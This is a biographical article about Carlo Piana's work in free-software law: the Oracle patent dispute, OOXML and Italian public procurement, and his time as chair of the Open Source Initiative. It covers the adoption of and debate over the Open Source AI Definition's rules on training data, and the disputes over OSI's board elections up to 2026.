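Oracle then sued Google over software patents in 2010, which weakened another part of Piana's argument. He had warned that if Sun collapsed, an investment fund might buy its patents and use them against free software, and he had offered Oracle's restraint as a reason to prefer it to other buyers. When an opponent of the MySQL deal reminded readers of this on LWN, Piana replied that he opposed software patent suits "by anybody against anybody", including this one, but stood by his support for the merger "100%". He wrote that he had never predicted what Oracle would do, and accurately quoted his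 earlier post, which said only that "to the best of my knowledge" it was not using its patents against free-software projects. He added that people inside Oracle had assured him that Google was a special case, but warned readers not to treat this as a reliable prediction.

### OOXML and Italian public purchasing

Piana also worked on the dispute over OOXML, the format in which Microsoft Office saves documents. Microsoft wanted it to become an international standard, although the OpenDocument Format was already one for office documents. Critics objected that a second standard would help preserve Microsoft's hold on office software. National standards bodies voted on the proposal, and in 2007 and 2008 Piana was a technical representative on the Italian committee for information technology. According to the Software Freedom Law Center's notes to his 2009 interview, he was still working on the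 issue and considered it "clearly an antitrust violation".

His part in Italy's purchasing rules is better documented. Article 68 of the Digital Administration Code governs how public bodies acquire software. In 2013 Piana represented FSFE and the foundation behind KDE, a free desktop system, on the panel that helped the national digital agency draft guidelines for applying the article. Aliprandi and Piana (2013) describe two reforms of the law. The first gave precedence to free software, programs developed in-house and programs reused from other public bodies, and the second added cloud services to the options.

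A public body must therefore consider free or reused software before it pays for a proprietary licence. But it must compare the options before choosing the free program. The government issued the final rules in December 2013. Array, Piana's firm, welcomed them in early 2014 and stressed that a purchase that broke them could be annulled, "at least in theory". In principle, this answers the objection to the Piedmont law, because the rules specify both a duty and a consequence. But Array's notes date from the first weeks after the rules appeared and do not report any annulled purchases or changes in what public bodies bought.

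## Director and chair of the Open Source Initiative

When Piana stood for the OSI board in 2022, he was already outspoken on the mailing list where OSI discusses new licences. The board, whose directors are volunteers with other jobs, makes the final decision on those licences, approves the budget, sets OSI's goals and oversees its staff.

### How OSI chooses its directors

The board has twelve seats, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Board of Directors*. Individual members vote on four of them, for two-year terms. Affiliate organisations, such as the Apache Software Foundation, vote on another four, for three-year terms. The board fills the last four itself. Both votes are advisory, and the board makes every formal appointment, although it has generally followed the voters' choices.

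The chair, also a volunteer, runs the board's meetings and speaks for the board in public, while the executive director manages the staff and programmes. When Piana was chair, the executive director was Stefano Maffulli, who had brought him into the Microsoft case almost twenty years earlier. Piana's predecessor, Maracke (2023), wrote in *A personal letter from Catharina Maracke, Chair of the Open Source Initiative* that Maffulli had "full responsibility for operational implementation". Much of what OSI did in Piana's year as chair was therefore the work of Maffulli and the staff.

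Piana's nomination came from OpenForum Europe, an OSI affiliate whose academy had made him a fellow. It argued that he came from the grassroots movement but that companies also considered him fair. An archived table, Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board of Directors*, dates his affiliate seat from 1 April 2022 and lists him as assistant secretary. (His current profile has 21 March 2022. In a statement on the same page he says he joined in 2021, which looks like a slip.)

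Maracke stepped down as chair because of the time the post required, but stayed on the board. Piana, whom she called her "long-term friend and mentor", succeeded her on 9 October 2023.

### The board under Piana

Piana chaired his first meeting on 20 October. According to the minutes (Open Source Initiative, 2023), Maffulli advised the board against expanding its programmes in 2024 and recommended investing in a definition of open-source AI. The directors weighed this against other commitments, including a policy alliance and licensing clinics. The discussion of priorities left ten minutes for all other business.

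In November the board approved a strategy and an outline budget for 2024, with Piana seconding. The estimated cost was "substantially higher" than OSI's 2023 revenue (Open Source Initiative, 2023). Piana had also been approaching possible new directors, and he seconded the invitation to Gaël Blondelle, who joined in January. The board continued to rule on licences throughout the year, for example approving version 3 of the Unicode License and rejecting the Open Source Protection License.

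The AI definition took up more and more of OSI's attention. The board set a deadline of October 2024 and required that the definition have the support of AI developers, deployers, users and people affected by AI decisions, and that some existing systems meet it. OSI's staff and a consultancy, Do Big Good, ran the consultation, and more than 50 volunteers from about 30 countries took part. By September 2024 the arguments were so heated that the board set up a mediation team to handle complaints at OSI's events.

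The newsletter Open Source Watch later said that Piana had helped write the definition. The Open Source Initiative's report on the process does not list him among the working-group members, reviewers or workshop participants. His documented role was to chair the board that commissioned and adopted the definition, which he then defended.

### What OSAID 1.0 requires

To make an AI model, programmers write a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model produces good results on its training data. Anyone with the weights can run the model, but reading them reveals little about why it behaves as it does.

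The Open Source Definition requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". OSI had to decide what that form is for AI. Under the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), that form consists of three things, which the Open Source Initiative (2024) set out in full in its minutes.

The three required components are the parameters, the complete source code used to train and run the system, and Data Information. The source code includes the code that filtered the data. Data Information is a description detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". It must cover where all the data came from and how the developers selected, labelled and processed it. The developers must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it, but they do not have to supply the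 data.

Everyone must have the same four freedoms with these materials as with free software. The code needs an OSI-approved licence. The definition leaves open whether the parameters need any licence, because they "may be free by their nature".

OSI arrived at its rule on training data through a vote and a test. Early in 2024, four groups of volunteers each examined one AI system and voted on which components people needed to study, use, modify and share it. Their votes put training data in the category "maybe required". OSI decided to require only components ranked above that category, a cutoff it called arbitrary in its own report, and then checked which systems would pass. It wanted to know whether a rule that didn't require the data would admit Pythia, a research model whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, while excluding Meta's Llama.

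Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed under OSI's rule, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Three others, including BLOOM, would have passed with a different licence. But most of the volunteer reviewers could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. OSI had also chosen the rule partly for the results it would give, so the list of passing systems shows that the rule is usable but does not show that it is right.

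### Piana's case for the definition

Piana explained his reasons at a conference on open-source law in December 2024. His first point, in slides titled *The Open Source AI Definition* (Piana, 2024), was that companies were already calling their models open source when they were far from it, and that the term would lose its meaning if OSI did nothing.

He then argued that open source is a means to an end, which he called "frictionless, permissionless innovation". People can build on a program without asking anyone because they have the four freedoms. In software, those freedoms depend on access to the source code and on permission from the licence. The term "open source" mentions only the source code but covers both. An AI model has no source code in the usual sense, so Piana wanted to start the definition from the freedoms and work out what they require.

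This led him to tell an audience of open-source lawyers that "licenses are not central any more". By his count, nine and a half of the ten rules in the Open Source Definition concern licensing, and the remaining half concerns access to source code. He also asked which intellectual property right, if any, controls a model's weights. If none does, nobody needs a licence to copy them, and a licence cannot supply what the developer has withheld. His position had changed greatly since 2005, when he wrote that the licence is what makes software free.

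His last reason was the EU's AI Act, which he thought regulated open-source AI "badly, alas!". The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibited practice or belong to certain types, such as chatbots. Providers of open general-purpose models also have fewer duties. A company can therefore save money by calling its model open source, so regulators need a way to check the label.

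That is a good argument for having a definition but a weaker argument for this particular definition, because the Act has its own test. According to the provisions on Piana's slides, a general-purpose model qualifies for the exemption if its licence is free and its provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Those provisions do not require anything like Data Information, so a model could fail the OSAID and still qualify.

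### The dispute over training data

Amanda Brock, a former OSI director and one of the first editors of the law journal Piana helped to start, still opposed the definition a year after its release, as did Bruce Perens, who drafted the original Open Source Definition. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025), which reports their views, lists the lack of a requirement for open training data first among the main criticisms. Others were that the term "open source" should not apply to AI at all, and that stretching it would make it useless.

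According to OSI's report, critics object that people need the training data to understand and improve a model, and should be able to reproduce it from the original materials. In his slides, Piana replies in one line that "Training data is not 'AI source code'", without explaining why. The best argument for his view is that developers often modify a model by training its existing weights further on new data, without going back to the old data, but some changes can't be made that way, which is the best argument against it.

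A hospital might train a model to find tumours in scans, using patient records it is not allowed to share. Under the OSAID, it can still call the model open source if it publishes the weights, the code and a full description of the records. Another hospital could then, without asking permission, use the code to train a similar model on its own scans or adapt the original to its own patients.

Suppose the model often misses tumours in young patients. An outside researcher can measure the problem by testing the model, and the description might show that few of the patients were young. But the researcher cannot check the scans for doctors' labelling errors, or correct the labels and retrain the model. With an ordinary open-source program, anyone could find the faulty line and fix it. The critics are right that the freedoms to study and modify are weaker here.

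The usual reply is that a stricter rule would leave the public with less. An article from All Things Open, a conference organiser, argues that compulsory publication could force developers to break copyright law, restrict open-source AI to smaller datasets and rule out any system built on private data such as medical records. Participants at OSI's first meeting on the subject had already asked whether scans of a single patient's tumour should ever be public, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Towards a definition of "Open Artificial Intelligence"*.

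This reply explains why the hospital cannot publish its records, but not why its model must be called open source, since the hospital could release the same files under another name. The medical example also supports an exception only for data that nobody may lawfully share, while the OSAID lets developers withhold even data that they could lawfully share.

Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla defended the definition in the press release from the Open Source Initiative (2024), saying that a "gold standard" no developer would meet could backfire. She quoted the rule as requiring enough information to recreate the system "using the same or similar data", but the adopted text does not contain those words. Without them, it is unclear how a skilled person with no patient records could build an equivalent of the hospital's model.

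Piana's example, Llama, is much easier to judge. He said Meta's licence restricts the fields in which people may use the model, or the kinds of business that may use it. Either restriction conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, and publishing all the training data would not change that. Llama 2 also failed OSI's review because it lacked required components. Critics of the definition did not want it to qualify either, and some complained that OSI had wasted time analysing it. The example fits awkwardly with Piana's remark about licences, because his complaint about Llama concerns its licence.

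### Adoption and handover

On 20 September 2024, before it voted on the definition, the board elected Tracy Hinds to succeed Piana as chair from 1 November, and Piana seconded the motion, according to the Open Source Initiative (2024). At the same meeting, the board named him as one of its two representatives on the committee that would maintain the OSAID.

On 27 October the directors met in Raleigh, North Carolina, their first in-person meeting since the pandemic. Piana moved the resolution to adopt version 1.0 of the definition, Hinds seconded it, and the other directors present approved it. Maracke and Josh Berkus were absent. OSI released the definition the next day.

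In the press release, Piana called the process "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair". In its report, however, OSI acknowledged that the rapid pace sometimes hindered consensus and that some companies had no time to agree on an official position. It also recorded complaints that the process was undemocratic and the choice of volunteers biased. Piana said in December that OSI had planned a slower start, but "hell broke loose" and it then hurried to consult the public.

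In his slides, Piana listed one board member, some funding and his own sleep as the year's losses. He did not name the director or the lost funders, but mentioned that the Sloan Foundation had contributed $250,000. According to the slides, he stepped down as chair on 28 October, the day of the release and four days before Hinds's term formally began. He remained a director, and Hinds presided at the board's meeting on 22 November (Open Source Initiative, 2024).

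Organisations that endorsed the definition at its launch included Mozilla, the Eclipse Foundation, Pythia's developer EleutherAI, and OpenForum Europe, which had nominated Piana for the board.

### The 2025 election

Piana's seat came up for election in March 2025, and OpenForum Europe nominated him again. Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* reports that he and Ruth Suehle, president of the Apache Software Foundation, won the two affiliate seats over two other valid candidates. The affiliates cast 48 ballots, 47 of them valid. McCoy Smith, an American lawyer, won the individual members' seat.

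OSI excluded three candidates across the two contests. Every director must sign a board agreement that requires them to "support publicly all Board decisions", even those on which the board was divided. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat and former OSI director, and Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy had campaigned to change this clause, which Fontana called a "code of silence". While voting was under way, OSI asked the candidates to sign the agreement. Fontana and Kuhn crossed out the clause and signed the rest. The third excluded candidate, Bentley Hensel, signed after the deadline.

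Kuhn maintained that he had signed, and accused OSI of tampering with the ballots. Maffulli answered that the two men had not signed the document the board sent them, which everyone else had accepted. Hinds said the agreement had existed in its current form for five years, and that no one had previously stood for election while publicly refusing to sign it.

OSI was entitled to apply the same terms to every candidate, but it would have avoided much of the dispute by collecting signatures before the vote. The clause also mattered more than usual because the board had just adopted the OSAID, which many community members opposed. A new director who thought the definition was wrong would have had to support it in public.

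The dispute probably affected Piana's contest, because the Open Source Initiative (OSI) lists Kuhn as a past candidate for an affiliate seat. OSI removed the excluded candidates before counting the votes, so the result does not show whether Piana would have beaten Kuhn.

### The cancelled election and the governance review

OSI held no election in 2026. In January, Deb Bryant, the interim executive director, proposed cancelling it. Two of the three staff members who had run previous elections had left, and a new executive director was due soon. Bryant also thought the elections had failed to achieve their purpose. In the Open Source Initiative's *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026), she called them "performatively democratic while being gameable" and said they represented only a small group.

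The directors debated this on 16 January. Open Source Initiative's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026) records Berkus as the only director who voted against the cancellation, so Piana, who was present, supported it. The same minutes describe OSI's finances as tight because its next grant from the Sloan Foundation was late.

In a reply on OSI's forum, *2026 OSI Elections Update*, shujisado (2026) wrote that the 2025 election had no major procedural faults that would have changed the result. Shujisado blamed the trouble on candidates and voters misunderstanding the board's job, rather than on the voting system, and described that job as overseeing OSI, not running its daily work or pursuing personal agendas.

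The board set up a working group to find a better way of choosing directors, with recommendations due by September 2026. Piana was one of its six initial members, all of them directors, and Suehle chaired it. In March the board discussed how to admit outsiders. Open Source Initiative's *2026-02-20 Board Meeting* (2026) records that the board, on Piana's motion, kept two directors in office until October although their terms were ending. The board was therefore choosing its own members without the advisory votes that had previously guided it.

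By 19 November, OSI's website showed much longer terms for some directors. Suehle's, for example, ran to February 2032 instead of March 2028. It is unclear from the list whether the change followed from the working group's recommendations. Hinds had left the board in September, according to Open Source Initiative's *Seat type*.

In autumn 2026, OSI also reopened discussion of its AI definition (OSAID) through a series of small meetings called Open Source AI Salons, with one scheduled in Raleigh on 21 October and another in Barcelona on 27 October. Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invites participants to discuss how the OSAID works in practice and help shape its future. Participants may not reveal who said what. Version 1.0 of the definition was still current two years after its release.

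Piana spent much of his time at Open Source Initiative (OSI) board meetings in 2026 on licences. In May he moved to reject four, including one from Dolby, and proposed the motion that lets the licence committee reject a proposal by itself when the applicant does not respond (OSI, *2026-05-22 Board Meeting*, 2026). He was still a director on 29 June, when he moved another licence decision (OSI minutes, 2026). OSI's *Status*, a list of directors from April, shows his term running to March 2028, so he was probably still on the board in December 2026. OSI's published rules require directors with five or more years of service to leave the board for at least a year before running again.
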